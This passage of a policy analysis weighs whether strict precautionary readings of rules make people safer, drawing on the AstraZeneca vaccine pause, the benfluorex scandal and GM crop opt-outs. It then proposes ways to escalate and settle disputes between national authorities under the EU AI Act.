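The opt-out did less to end the deadlock over authorisations. *GM crops an uneasy truce hangs over Europe*, a 2015 article in The Conversation, described interviews in which national representatives suggested that some states would be less likely to impose safeguard bans, but that the opt-out would hardly change their votes on new crops. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed in April 2015, but the European Parliament rejected it that October. A ban on using imported feed would have interfered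 with trade much more than a ban on planting.

EU lawmakers have kept the approach for new techniques such as gene editing. A regulation that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 exempts plants from the GMO rules if their changes are small and could also have arisen through conventional breeding, according to Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). States can still prohibit farmers from growing plants with more extensive changes, even if the EU has authorised them.

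## Does the strictest reading make people safer?

The strictest reading makes people safer when the suspected harm is serious and hard to undo, and when people lose little by going without the product. Otherwise it can cause more deaths than it prevents. In March 2021 most EU countries paused a Covid vaccine over a real but very rare side effect, and one model suggests that the pause did far more harm than the side effect would have done over the same period. By contrast, France kept a drug for diabetic patients on sale for years after it had left the Spanish and Italian markets, and the drug probably killed at least 500 people over the whole time it was sold.

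Stricter authorities let fewer unsafe products through, but they also restrict more products that are safe enough. Strictness therefore helps only where letting unsafe products through does more damage than restricting safe ones.

### What strictness can protect

A strict authority can give the others an early warning. Italy's medicines agency raised doubts about the French drug, benfluorex, 11 years before France suspended it. In principle, an agency can share its data without restricting anything, but other agencies can ignore a file more easily than a ban. Bans have a drawback as warnings, though, if each one binds the whole EU, because the occasional mistakes of 27 authorities add up.

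Strictness is also valuable where harm is permanent. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up thalidomide by repeatedly asking for more data. Seventeen American children were born with its effects, compared with more than 10,000 worldwide. But delay can do permanent harm too. Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic* that a week without a vaccine is a week at higher risk of dying from the disease. That objection is weaker for most AI tools, since few people are permanently harmed when an employer has to read CVs by hand.

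The third argument is that a company has more incentive to run a missing study quickly if it cannot sell its product until the study is done. This works only if the company expects enough sales to pay for the study. Before 2004, drug companies facing a country's objection often gave up on selling there instead. Regulators can also order studies while a product stays on sale. They did this with hydroxyethyl starch infusions, but in the meantime hospitals kept giving the infusions to patients who should not have received them.

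### What strictness can cost

The most obvious harm from keeping a product off the market is that people lose its benefits. That loss is large for vaccines in a pandemic, but patients would have lost almost nothing without benfluorex, which did very little good.

People who lose a product usually turn to something else, which may be worse. An employer that cannot buy an assessed hiring tool might paste CVs into a general chatbot that nobody has tested for hiring. But the replacement can also be safer. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) summarises a study which found that demand in Italy shifted toward Pfizer's vaccine when the country paused AstraZeneca's.

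Strict readings also take up engineers' time with paperwork. Some of that work is useful, because a provider has to measure its error rates for different groups of applicants before it can document them. The waste is clearer when authorities in several countries ask for different tests of the same thing, since the second and third tests add little safety. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the effort under the AI Act is useful and how much is wasted.

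Finally, a restriction may frighten people away from a product, or a whole class of products, even after the authority lifts it. Supporters of precaution instead expect people to trust a regulator that visibly puts safety first. Researchers could test this in 2021, because some countries paused the vaccine and others did not.

### AstraZeneca: a real risk and a costly pause

The Commission approved AstraZeneca's Covid vaccine for the whole EU in January 2021, but each country ran its own vaccination campaign and could stop using the vaccine. In early March, doctors reported blood clots in people who had recently received it. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended it, including Germany, France, Italy and Spain, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The EMA was already investigating and described the pauses as a precaution.

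EMA and the German authorities used different figures. EMA compared all reported clots with the normal rate and found no excess, with 30 cases among about 5 million people by 10 March. The Germans counted one rare type, clots in the veins that drain the brain, and found seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than they would normally expect.

On 18 March, PRAC concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and that it did not raise the overall risk of clots. EMA's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) also describes 25 cases of rare clots among about 20 million people, for which a link to the vaccine was possible but unproven. Most countries resumed vaccination within days, but Denmark and Norway never did. On 7 April, PRAC listed unusual clots with low blood platelets as a very rare side effect. NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *AstraZeneca's COVID-19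 vaccine* reports that PRAC had reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million vaccinated people. That is about one reported case per 290,000 people and one death per 1.4 million.

So the cautious countries were right that the vaccine could cause a dangerous disorder, but the pause is much harder to defend. Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021), in *Interrupting vaccination policies*, simulated the epidemic in Italy and France with and without a pause. They assumed each country was vaccinating 100,000 people a day and counted the extra Covid deaths over the following 500 days.

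| Length of the pause | Extra deaths, Italy | Extra deaths, France |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 |

Italy's figures are higher because the virus was spreading faster there. For comparison, a country vaccinating at that pace would have withheld 700,000 doses by pausing for a week. At the death rate PRAC reported in April, those doses would have caused about half a death.

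Faranda and colleagues call their figures order-of-magnitude estimates. The model treats every vaccination as AstraZeneca's, although countries went on using other vaccines, so it probably overstates the deaths caused by a pause. In the model, doubling the pace of vaccination after the pause cut the extra deaths by about half. But the estimated deaths caused by a pause exceed those it prevented by so much that even large errors would not change the conclusion. If the model exaggerated the deaths tenfold and doctors had reported only one fatal clot in ten, a week's pause in Italy would still have caused 79 deaths and prevented about five.

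The loss from a pause depended on who was waiting for a dose and how common the virus was. Pugh and colleagues cite estimates that Covid killed about 0.3% of infected people aged 55 to 59 but 8.3% of those over 80, so a pause was more dangerous in countries that had not yet vaccinated their oldest people.

Pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine did less lasting damage to public confidence than many experts feared. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with 9 that did not. First-dose uptake afterwards was 0.52% lower in the countries that paused, a difference that chance could easily explain. This comparison could miss a real effect, because people in countries that carried on also heard the news. Carrieri and colleagues avoided that problem by comparing more than 35,000 people's answers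 to the same EU-wide survey before and after the suspensions. The share unwilling to be vaccinated rose by 4 percentage points in the week after the suspensions, then mostly fell back. Almost all of the rise was among people with low trust in science. Their method cannot separate the effect of the suspensions from that of the reports of clots, which would have worried people anyway.

The pause also taught regulators little, because the evidence came from people who had already had the vaccine and EMA would have collected it anyway. The United Kingdom never paused, yet on 7 April it announced that people under 30 would be offered a different vaccine. That was probably close to the right answer. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60*, which used Italian data, estimates that the vaccine would prevent only 0.7 Covid deaths for each death it caused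 among people in their twenties. That estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 0.27 to 2.11, but the balance was favourable in the other age groups. The strict reading was therefore defensible for young adults, but an outright suspension also withheld the vaccine from everyone else, which was wrong for nearly all of them.

### Benfluorex: the warning France did not act on

The French company Servier sold benfluorex from 1976 as Mediator, mainly for overweight people with diabetes, though doctors also prescribed it for weight loss. About 300,000 French patients took it each year, according to *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease*. It is chemically related to fenfluramine, an appetite suppressant that Servier took off the market in 1997 because it damaged heart valves.

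Italy's medicines agency alerted EMA in 1998 and sent several detailed reports. PharmTech's *Drug Scandal Shocks France* reports that Italy and France jointly led the European inquiry that followed. The inquiry did not produce an EU-wide restriction. The official French investigation, *Enquête sur le MEDIATOR* (Bensadon, Marie and Morelle, 2011), later reconstructed the events from about a hundred interviews and 40 years of files. It concluded that France should have withdrawn the drug in 1999, as Le Quotidien du Médecin's *La responsabilité de l'Agence européenne du médicament pointée du doigt* reported.

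In 2003 doctors in Spain attributed a case of heart valve disease to benfluorex. The drug left the Spanish market that year at Servier's request, according to *The Mediator disaster* (2019) by Prescrire, an independent French drug bulletin. *Drug-Induced- or Rheumatic- Valvular Heart Disease in Patients Exposed to Benfluorex* instead dates the Spanish withdrawal to 2005, and the Italian one to 2004. From 2006, only France, Portugal and Cyprus still allowed it.

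The warning may have failed to spread partly because of how the drug left Spain. When a company quietly gives up a market, other states have no contested ban to examine, and Servier could go on selling in France, its home country. The French agency kept asking for new studies. It narrowed the permitted uses in 2007 but approved generic versions in 2008. It suspended the drug in November 2009, after a hospital study in Brest linked it to valve disease and the national health insurance fund found that patients who took it were four times as likely to need a valve replaced. EMA recommended withdrawal throughout the EU the next month.

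The health insurance fund estimated 500 deaths from valve disease. Two researchers at Inserm, the French medical research institute, estimated about 1,300 deaths and 3,100 hospital admissions from 1976 to 2009 (Medical Xpress, *'Fen-phen' derived drug responsible for thousands of hospitalizations and deaths in France*, 2012). Three Servier employees disputed the Inserm estimate on five points of method in a *Letter to the Editor* (Deltour, Coste and Tupinon-Mathieu, 2012).

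Nobody has published an estimate of the deaths from the years when France lagged behind. If the deaths had been spread evenly, the six years from 2004 to 2009 would account for roughly 90 to 230 of them. This is only a guide, because use varied from year to year and valve damage can kill long after a patient stops the drug.

There was hardly any benefit to weigh against those deaths. Prescrire had questioned since 1986 whether benfluorex did anything for diabetes. A randomised trial, *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex*, eventually compared it with pioglitazone, another diabetes drug. Benfluorex controlled blood sugar less well, and 82 patients taking it developed new or worse valve leakage, compared with 33 on pioglitazone. The leaks were mostly slight and caused no symptoms during the trial.

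Benfluorex strongly supports the argument about incentives. French officials asked for evidence for ten years, but the company had no reason to hurry while the drug stayed on sale. Strictness also had the advantage that patients could switch to better treatments. People who had to wait for a vaccine had no such alternative unless their country had spare doses of another one.

### What research on drug approval adds

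Two cases cannot show which mistake is usually worse. The best-known attempts to measure this come from the United States, where a single agency decides.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, studied laws that let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access to medicines saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. As an extreme upper limit, they estimated that drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of 56,000 years. On these figures, the benefit of faster reviews outweighed the harm. But they calculated the benefit by converting an economic gain into years of life, and they counted harm only from drugs that were eventually withdrawn. A French version of that calculation in 2008 would have recorded no harm from benfluorex, which had not yet been withdrawn.

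Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, compared, for different diseases, the harm of approving an ineffective drug with the harm of rejecting an effective one. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass a trial. The researchers concluded that regulators should accept a chance of 24% to 28% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments. For prostate cancer the best figure was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was too lenient.

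That result matters more for the AI Act than the overall balance does. One level of caution was too strict for one disease and too lenient for another, and an authority that always prefers the strictest reading would make the same error. There seems to be no study of whether the most cautious agency should prevail when several judge the same product, as happens in the EU.

### What carries over to AI

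A wrongly blocked AI system is easier to restore than a wrongly halted vaccination campaign, provided that the company has not left the market for good. OpenAI switched ChatGPT back on in Italy after about four weeks, and a blocked hiring tool could return in an afternoon. Some wrongly cleared systems are also easy to correct, because a provider can update every copy at once.

Some steps are permanent. Meta cannot remove the influence of a person's posts from a model it has already trained, and nobody can recall an intimate image that has spread online. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot take it back. The case for a strict reading is strongest for these steps, before a company takes them.

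Whether pausing sales of an AI tool yields information depends on what authorities want to learn. They can measure how accurately a hiring tool scores CVs while it is off the market by running it on several thousand old applications, which takes days, whereas a drug trial takes years. But to learn whether recruiters overrule the tool's ranking, they have to watch recruiters using it. A ban would prevent this, so restricting the tool and requiring monitoring would be a better way to find out.

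Italy's ChatGPT ban is the closest thing to an experiment on how a strict reading affects users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first days of the ban, experienced Italian developers produced about as much as before, apart from small losses on routine tasks. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days, perhaps because they no longer spent time correcting ChatGPT's mistakes. *Beyond Code* (2025) instead reports an 8.7% fall in Italian developers' productivity in the first week. Both studies cover early 2023 models, which were far less capable than today's, so a ban now would probably harm developers' productivity more.

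Some Italians evaded the ban. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), Kreitmeir and Raschky show that Google searches for VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose after the ban began, as did use of one route into Tor, a network that does the same. These figures don't show how many people reached ChatGPT that way. Anyone who did used it without the age check and clearer notices that OpenAI later added to end the ban. Others could switch to rival chatbots, which the authority had not examined. A ban on one product by one authority is therefore likely to move some use to services or routes that the authority isn't monitoring, more so for a free chatbot than for software that a company buys under contract.

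### AI features withheld from the EU

Companies often blame EU rules when they launch a product late in Europe. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Regulation, usually data protection law, was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months.

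The UK is a useful comparison because its data protection law is broadly the same as the EU's. GovAI attributes the difference between them to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to language models. This suggests that the interpretation of a rule, as well as its text, affects what people can buy. But the gap is only four percentage points, and companies may have other reasons to treat a market of 27 countries differently.

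The delays seem to have mattered little for access to the best models. Europeans waited for the top-ranked model only once, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus reached the EU's web users 71 days late, though developers could use it from the start. GovAI found no delayed or withheld public release in the first five months of 2026, and suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater obstacle. Several features that companies had held back, including ChatGPT's voice mode, later arrived, as Lagercrantz noted for the think tank CEPA.

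The most prominent product missing in late 2026 is Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, which is available in the EU on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access, and argues that the Commission's reading would expose users' data to any assistant without proper protection. The Commission replies that nothing in the law prevents a launch and that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, according to *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026). As of October, the wait was expected to last at least another five months or so, according to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026). Although Apple presents the strict reading as less safe, the dispute is about competition, so it should not count as evidence for or against strict safety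 rules.

Estimates of what Europeans lose from delayed AI are weak. ACT, a trade group for small technology firms, surveyed companies in the EU and UK and put the average loss at between €94,000 and €322,000 a year per firm, but the firms reported their own losses to a group that lobbies for them. In *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025), the consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb say companies should meet European standards of safety and privacy, but there is no estimate of how much harm the delays prevented.

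Authorities have no comparable figures for AI. The German authorities could recognise seven cases as too many because they knew how many people had been vaccinated and how often such clots occur anyway. For a hiring tool, an authority would need to know how many applicants the tool wrongly rejected, how many it assessed, and how often human recruiters make the same mistake. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which may reveal some of the wrongful rejections, but the count will be too low because most misjudged applicants will never find out. Until authorities collect the other two figures, they cannot say whether a strict reading of the rules for hiring tools has made anyone safer.

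### When a temporary restriction works better than a permanent one

Suppose an AI system does 1 unit of good a month if it is safe and 10 units of harm if it is not. Restricting it for a month is worthwhile if the chance that it is unsafe is above 1 in 11, or about 9%, because the expected harm then exceeds the expected good. The table shows what four policies achieve over a year compared with leaving the system alone, assuming that a decisive test takes three months and that an authority bans the system if the system fails.

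| Policy | 20% chance that it is unsafe | 5% chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban, no test | +14.4 | −5.4 |
| Three-month pause with a test | +21.6 | +3.2 |
| Three-month pause, no test | +3.6 | −1.4 |
| Stays on sale during the test | +18.0 | +4.5 |

With a 5% chance of danger, a permanent ban does more harm than good, but a pause with a test is worth having. Nearly all of the gain comes from the test. A pause that expires without one achieves little in the first column and does harm in the second.

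If the test takes equally long either way, leaving the system on sale is better below the 9% threshold, and pausing it is better above. But the test may take longer while the product stays on sale, as it did with benfluorex. If a company that is still selling stretches a three-month study to a year or more, the last row falls to zero, and pausing becomes the better choice even for a system that is probably safe. Authorities can reduce this problem by setting a deadline for the study and automatically restricting the product if the company misses it.

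A temporary strict default therefore does better than a permanent one if three conditions hold. The authority must name the evidence that would change its mind, somebody must be able to produce that evidence within months, and people must be able to manage without the product until then. The AstraZeneca pause met the first two conditions but not the third, at least in countries short of other vaccines. The restriction should also cover only the uses in doubt. An authority that doubts a hiring tool's accuracy on CVs by second-language speakers could require human review of those applications only.

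The restriction also has to end unless somebody justifies it again. Emergency measures under EU data protection law lapse after three months, so the authority must go to the European Data Protection Board or drop the measure. Articles 79 to 81 of the AI Act set no review date for a restriction that spreads under the silence rule, so a temporary precaution could become permanent because nobody looked at it again.

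A permanent ban is still the right choice where no test would change the answer, as with tools built to make intimate images of people without their consent. The same may be true of a few uses whose harm would be too large to risk even once. But for most of the systems that national authorities will disagree about, such as tools that rank job applicants, the doubt comes from missing evidence that somebody could collect.

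## How could disputes between AI authorities be escalated and settled?

EU lawmakers could make disputes over AI systems easier to settle by borrowing from medicines law, which requires an objecting agency to show a defined risk, sends unresolved disagreements to specialists automatically, and lets agencies contest approvals as well as bans. The AI Act already provides parts of such a system, including a panel of independent scientists and a forum for national inspectors. But AI systems reach the market without a common file for authorities to refer to in a dispute, and many disputes will concern fairness, which specialists cannot settle alone.

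### What an authority may object to

Articles 79 and 81 of the AI Act do not specify the grounds on which a country can object to another country's restriction. An understaffed office can therefore stop a doubtful ban from spreading to other countries by sending a short letter. But the Commission may then receive a dispute without knowing whether the authorities disagree about the law, the evidence, the acceptable level of risk or the timing.

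Medicines agencies must meet a much narrower test, "potential serious risk to public health". An AI version of this test would have to cover fundamental rights as well as health and safety. It could also rule out objections based only on national habit, such as one authority's preference for a particular benchmark.

Under a narrow test, an authority whose real concern falls outside it will either drop the matter or disguise it as doubt about the data. Lawmakers could make this less likely by accepting all four kinds of disagreement and requiring the objector to say which one it has. A dispute over the word "influence" would go straight to the Commission and, if necessary, to a court, while a dispute over a test sample would go to scientists. Some authorities would still choose the wrong category, but scientists who found that nobody disputed the data could send the case back within weeks.

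### Who assesses the evidence

Article 68 of the Act lets the scientific panel support the AI Office in the Union safeguard procedure, but the Commission does not have to ask for its help. Lawmakers could require the panel's opinion whenever authorities disagree about evidence.

The harder choice is who should sit on the panel. The Commission selects its members for their expertise, much as EFSA recruits its panels for food safety, whereas EMA's committees have members from every member state. In food law, the states meet as a group only after the scientists have finished, in the kind of committee that deadlocked over genetically modified crops. *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority* (Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson, 2020) compares the two agencies and argues that EFSA's work would be less politicised if it adopted some of EMA's structures.

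The argument is plausible, since governments repeatedly voted against EFSA's advice on modified maize. But Chatzopoulou and colleagues report that people accept genetic modification more readily in medicine than in food, which could explain much of the difference. Hiring tools and facial recognition will probably divide governments more like modified crops than like blood pressure tablets, so copying EMA's committees might not reduce political conflict.

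As a compromise, panel members could write the opinion with two assessors, one from each side of the dispute, as EMA's rapporteurs do. This would let the objecting country take part in the analysis without controlling the result. Under the new Article 75a, the AI Office can already appoint experts from national authorities, with their employer's agreement, for the systems it supervises itself.

The Council of the EU's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a working document from the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, would have let member states consult the panel's experts without involving the Commission. Lawmakers left this out of the final law and changed only the fees that states may have to pay.

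### Who decides

The AI Board could decide by majority, as the European Data Protection Board does. National authorities would find it harder to resent a result they had voted on together. But the 27 governments may vote according to their interests instead of the evidence, and many members would not have read the file. The Board's standing group of market surveillance authorities is better suited to the earlier stage, where it could try for 60 days to reach agreement, as the coordination group does for medicines.

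The Commission decides faster and already has the power to settle these disputes, but it also writes the guidelines in dispute. Medicines law limits the same conflict by making the Commission explain any departure from the scientific opinion and by letting a qualified majority of member states block its draft. The Commission has to give the states a real vote. In 2013 an EU court annulled the authorisation of the Amflora potato, a modified crop, because the Commission had not properly involved the committee of member states.

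A new agency would be more independent than an office inside the Commission. In its 2023 negotiating position on the original AI Act, Parliament wanted the AI Office to be a separate EU body that would mediate serious disagreements between national authorities, but the final law made it part of the Commission. Some legal scholars have since suggested giving it more independence, on the model of agencies such as the European Medicines Agency.

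EU case law limits the powers an agency could have. In *Meroni* (1958) the Court of Justice held that EU institutions cannot hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. In 2014 it allowed the EU's securities regulator to ban certain trades in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions for doing so. An agency could probably decide whether a system meets a numerical limit, but deciding how much unfairness is acceptable looks like the kind of discretion the Court reserves for the institutions. This is one reason EMA gives opinions and the Commission issues the decisions. The same division would suit AI and would avoid spending years setting up a new body.

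### Binding mediation in finance

The power to bind national authorities achieves little if nobody uses it. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, have had a power of binding mediation since they began work in 2011. Under Article 19 of their founding regulations, when national supervisors disagree about a cross-border firm, the EU authority sets a time limit for conciliation. If conciliation fails, it can order the supervisors to act in a particular way. If a supervisor ignores the order, the EU authority can in some cases address its decision directly to the firm.

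The three authorities have very rarely issued such a decision. Normally one national supervisor has to ask for help against another, and both belong to the board that votes on the outcome. A supervisor that wins a dispute may later need the loser's cooperation on another bank. The authorities can also use this power only in situations named in other financial laws.

The rare use of binding orders may partly be a good sign, because supervisors who know an order is possible have a reason to compromise, but the number of decisions doesn't show how often this happens. Lawmakers were concerned enough to change the rules in 2019, requiring supervisors to report certain failures to agree so that escalation would no longer depend entirely on one of them complaining.

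Under EU medicines law, a dispute that national agencies don't resolve by a deadline goes automatically to the EMA, so no agency has to choose whether to take another to arbitration. AI disputes could work the same way. Under the present AI Act, a dispute begins only if one authority restricts a product and another publicly opposes the restriction. A similar arrangement in financial regulation has left mediation almost unused.

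### What the EU institutions wanted in 2026

The Digital Omnibus could have changed the procedure for disputes, but the negotiations were mostly about which systems the AI Office should supervise. In a joint opinion on 20 January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported putting the AI Office in charge of AI in very large platforms. But they doubted that a duty to cooperate would be enough for national authorities to act if the AI Office was slow or unwilling, according to DLA Piper's *Navigating Simplification Without Sacrificing Safeguards* (2026).

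In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) also asked for the EDPB to have observer status at AI Board meetings and for the law's articles to draw a clear boundary between the AI Office and the EDPS. The final law does not grant the observer status, and it draws the boundary only in its introductory recitals.

The position that the Council of the EU agreed on 13 March called for a list of the areas where national authorities would stay in charge, including law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*. Most of that list survived.

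Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The position included a fallback for very large platforms, summarised in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. If the Commission had not opened proceedings over an infringement, the country where the platform had its main establishment could have acted instead. This would have addressed the data protection bodies' worry about a passive AI Office, but it would also have sent many cases to Ireland, where several of the largest platforms are based, and repeated the bottleneck that slowed data protection cases.

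Negotiators dropped the fallback. Parliament approved the agreed text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to a European Parliament summary. National authorities can only send the AI Office a reasoned request.

### Staff

Arbitrating disputes takes staff, and the AI Office has few to spare. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's powers over general-purpose models began. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times report that the AI safety unit has about 40 people and that staffing and budget limits have hampered enforcement. These units deal with general-purpose models and are only part of the AI Office, so their size is a rough guide to its capacity to judge hiring tools. Ireland's data protection authority has several times as many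 staff and still took years over its largest cases.

The European Union promised the AI Office "adequate resources" in the Omnibus but left the amount to the ordinary budget process. The AI Office can recover its costs from a company that breaks the rules, but that would not pay for arbitration that clears a product.

If each dispute takes four months of one expert's time, 20 disputes a year, the number that reached the medicines coordination group in 2013, would need about seven full-time staff. The 2006 number, 86, would need about 29. A new arbitration system can expect the higher figure at first, before authorities have past decisions to learn from. Under medicines law, national agencies share the work by supplying the rapporteurs' teams. The same approach would be cheaper for the AI Office than hiring a separate staff of arbitrators.

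### Deadlines and the meantime

The Commission's deadline under Article 81 runs from the notification, so a late objection can halve the time it has to decide. The Act also sets aside no time for authorities to negotiate. Running the deadline from the objection instead would remove the incentive to object late. Allowing 30 days for negotiation, 60 for an expert panel's opinion and 30 for a decision would take four months. This is shorter than the process for medicines, and many software tests take days, but the timetable would fail if companies could pause the process for as long as they liked. Lawmakers could cap each pause at a month and let the panel decide on the evidence it has.

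During a dispute, the Act limits the restriction to the country that imposed it. This is reasonable because each country bears the consequences of its own caution. The rule that treats silence as agreement is harder to defend, since an authority may stay silent only because nobody there reviewed the case.

A modest fix would be to require three other authorities, chosen by rota, to read each notification and reply. If each had a 95% chance of recognising a mistaken ban and their errors were independent, all three would miss about one mistaken ban in 8,000. Real errors are not independent, so the true failure rate would be higher, but at least silence would no longer count as agreement. The work would be manageable, since if every country notified ten restrictions a year, each authority would have to review 30 files instead of 260. An expiry date for each restriction would be a further safeguard.

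### Contesting a lenient decision

Lawmakers would have to make the largest change here, because Article 81, unlike medicines law and data protection law, offers no way to contest a lenient decision.

The simplest option is to let any authority refer a system that another has examined and cleared. But authorities will often let a system through without a written decision, because an authority that never asks for a company's documents issues none. The Irish authority likewise issued no decision on Meta's training plan. The right to refer should therefore also cover an authority's failure to act, perhaps after it has had 60 days to respond to another authority's request.

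To use such a right, an authority needs to find doubtful systems. It would naturally look in the EU database for tools that providers have classified as exempt under Article 6(3). The Omnibus made this harder by deleting two entries from the registration form: the summary of the reasons for the exemption and the list of countries where the system is on sale. The change saves companies perhaps an hour of work, but it removes the quickest way for an inspector in Vienna to see that a Spanish tool is on the Austrian market and why its provider considers it exempt.

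The right to refer creates uncertainty for companies, which could face a challenge from any of 26 other authorities after satisfying their own. A time limit would help, as would requiring a second authority to support the referral. If a tool operates in only one country, other authorities may have little interest in its effects, so the Commission or that country's equality body should also be able to refer it.

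### The job-application tool again

In the earlier example, Spain accepted a Spanish company's job-application tool as exempt from the high-risk rules, and Austria withdrew it from sale. Under a procedure closely modelled on medicines law, Spain would be the reference state and would have to send its written reasons to the other 11 countries where the tool is on sale. Suppose it did so on 1 March 2028, each stage took its full time, and the company needed a month to answer questions.

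| | Present procedure | Medicines-style procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement becomes formal | 10 July, when Spain objects to Austria's ban | 30 May, when Austria objects to Spain's acceptance |
| Negotiation between authorities | None required | Until 29 July |
| Expert opinion | Optional | 27 October |
| Binding decision | By 2 November | About 17 December |
| Sales in Austria meanwhile | Stopped from 2 May | Continue, unless the risk is urgent |
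| Possible results | Ban upheld or rejected | Ban, acceptance, or acceptance with conditions |
| If nobody objects | Austria's ban spreads | Spain's acceptance stands |

The medicines route takes about six weeks longer if it runs to the end. But the coordination group settles most medicines disputes, and if this one ended at that stage, the company would have an answer by the end of July.

Whichever default lawmakers choose for undisputed cases will decide many cases that no one examines, and neither default is safe for a tool like this. The rota would work with either default, since it would require someone to read the file before either interpretation took effect everywhere.

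The expert stage could also shift the authorities' argument to a measured effect. Austria says that the ranking influences whom employers invite, and scientists could test this by giving recruiters the same applications in random order. If applicants near the top received more invitations whatever their qualifications, the order would clearly matter. How much influence is too much would remain a legal question.

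As a compromise, the company might keep the exemption on condition that recruiters record their own judgement of each application before they see the tool's ranking. The ranking would then be closer to a check on completed human work, which Article 6(3) allows. Article 81 does not provide for such a compromise, so a company that wanted one would have to negotiate it with each authority.

### Where the comparison with medicines fails

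In a medicines dispute, every concerned state already has the same application and assessment, because it receives them before the product goes on sale there. Most AI systems never go through such a step. The provider keeps the documents, each authority asks for what it wants, and the file on an exempt tool may be a few pages long. An arbitrator would have to assemble a common file after the dispute had started, which would take time that medicines law does not need to allow for. Lawmakers could require the provider to send every authority in the dispute any documents it had sent to one of them.

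Naming a reference state is also harder. Choosing the company's home country, the obvious option, would bring back the Irish bottleneck and reward companies that move. Giving the role to the first authority to open an investigation would avoid these problems, but authorities might then race to open well-known cases.

AI systems also change after release. A tablet's formula stays the same unless the company applies to vary it, so an opinion from October still describes the product in December. The Spanish tool might change every week, and another company owns the underlying model and can change that too. A decision about one version would soon be out of date, and a provider could escape an unfavourable decision by releasing a slightly different tool. The arbitrator could instead rule on a feature, such as any ranking that recruiters see before they form their own view. This would last longer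 and help makers of similar tools, but it comes closer to writing a general rule, which governments may not want the Commission to do case by case.

The deepest difference concerns fundamental rights. For example, the earlier CV-scoring tool's match with recruiters drops to 70% for second-language applicants. The test included 300 such applications, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points either way. Scientists could therefore confirm that the gap is real, but their data would not show whether employers should tolerate it.

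More data might not settle which measure of fairness to use. One common definition requires applicants with the same score to be equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group, and another requires equal error rates across groups. Researchers have proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both if the share of suitable applicants differs between groups. Choosing between them therefore requires a value judgement. Medicines committees make such judgements too, but the patient who risks the side effect usually also gets the benefit, whereas a hiring tool saves the employer time and its mistakes harm the applicants it wrongly rejects.

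An opinion on a rights dispute should come partly from people who work on discrimination, such as the national equality bodies. The Omnibus somewhat weakens their position. Under the amended Article 77, they request documents from the market surveillance authority instead of the provider, though they keep any powers they have under other laws. An equality body that thinks an authority has been too lenient may therefore need that authority's help to prove it.

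### What to leave to member states

If some disagreements are about values, perhaps no one should settle them for all 27 countries at once. National discretion has advantages. Governments answer to voters who differ in how much they trust employers or the police, and national inspectors know the local language and labour market. If one country misreads a rule, the damage stays there, and other countries can learn from the results. The pauses in AstraZeneca vaccinations, for example, let researchers compare countries.

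Divergence between countries would burden small companies most, since they would need to comply with as many as 27 interpretations of one law. Residents of a lenient country would also have less protection than their neighbours. These drawbacks seem hard to justify for rules on accuracy or resistance to hacking, where people everywhere want much the same thing.

The AI Act already leaves some choices to member states. Article 2 lets them keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI. Article 5 lets them decide, within EU limits, whether their police may use live facial recognition in public places. Both provisions resemble the opt-out for genetically modified crops.

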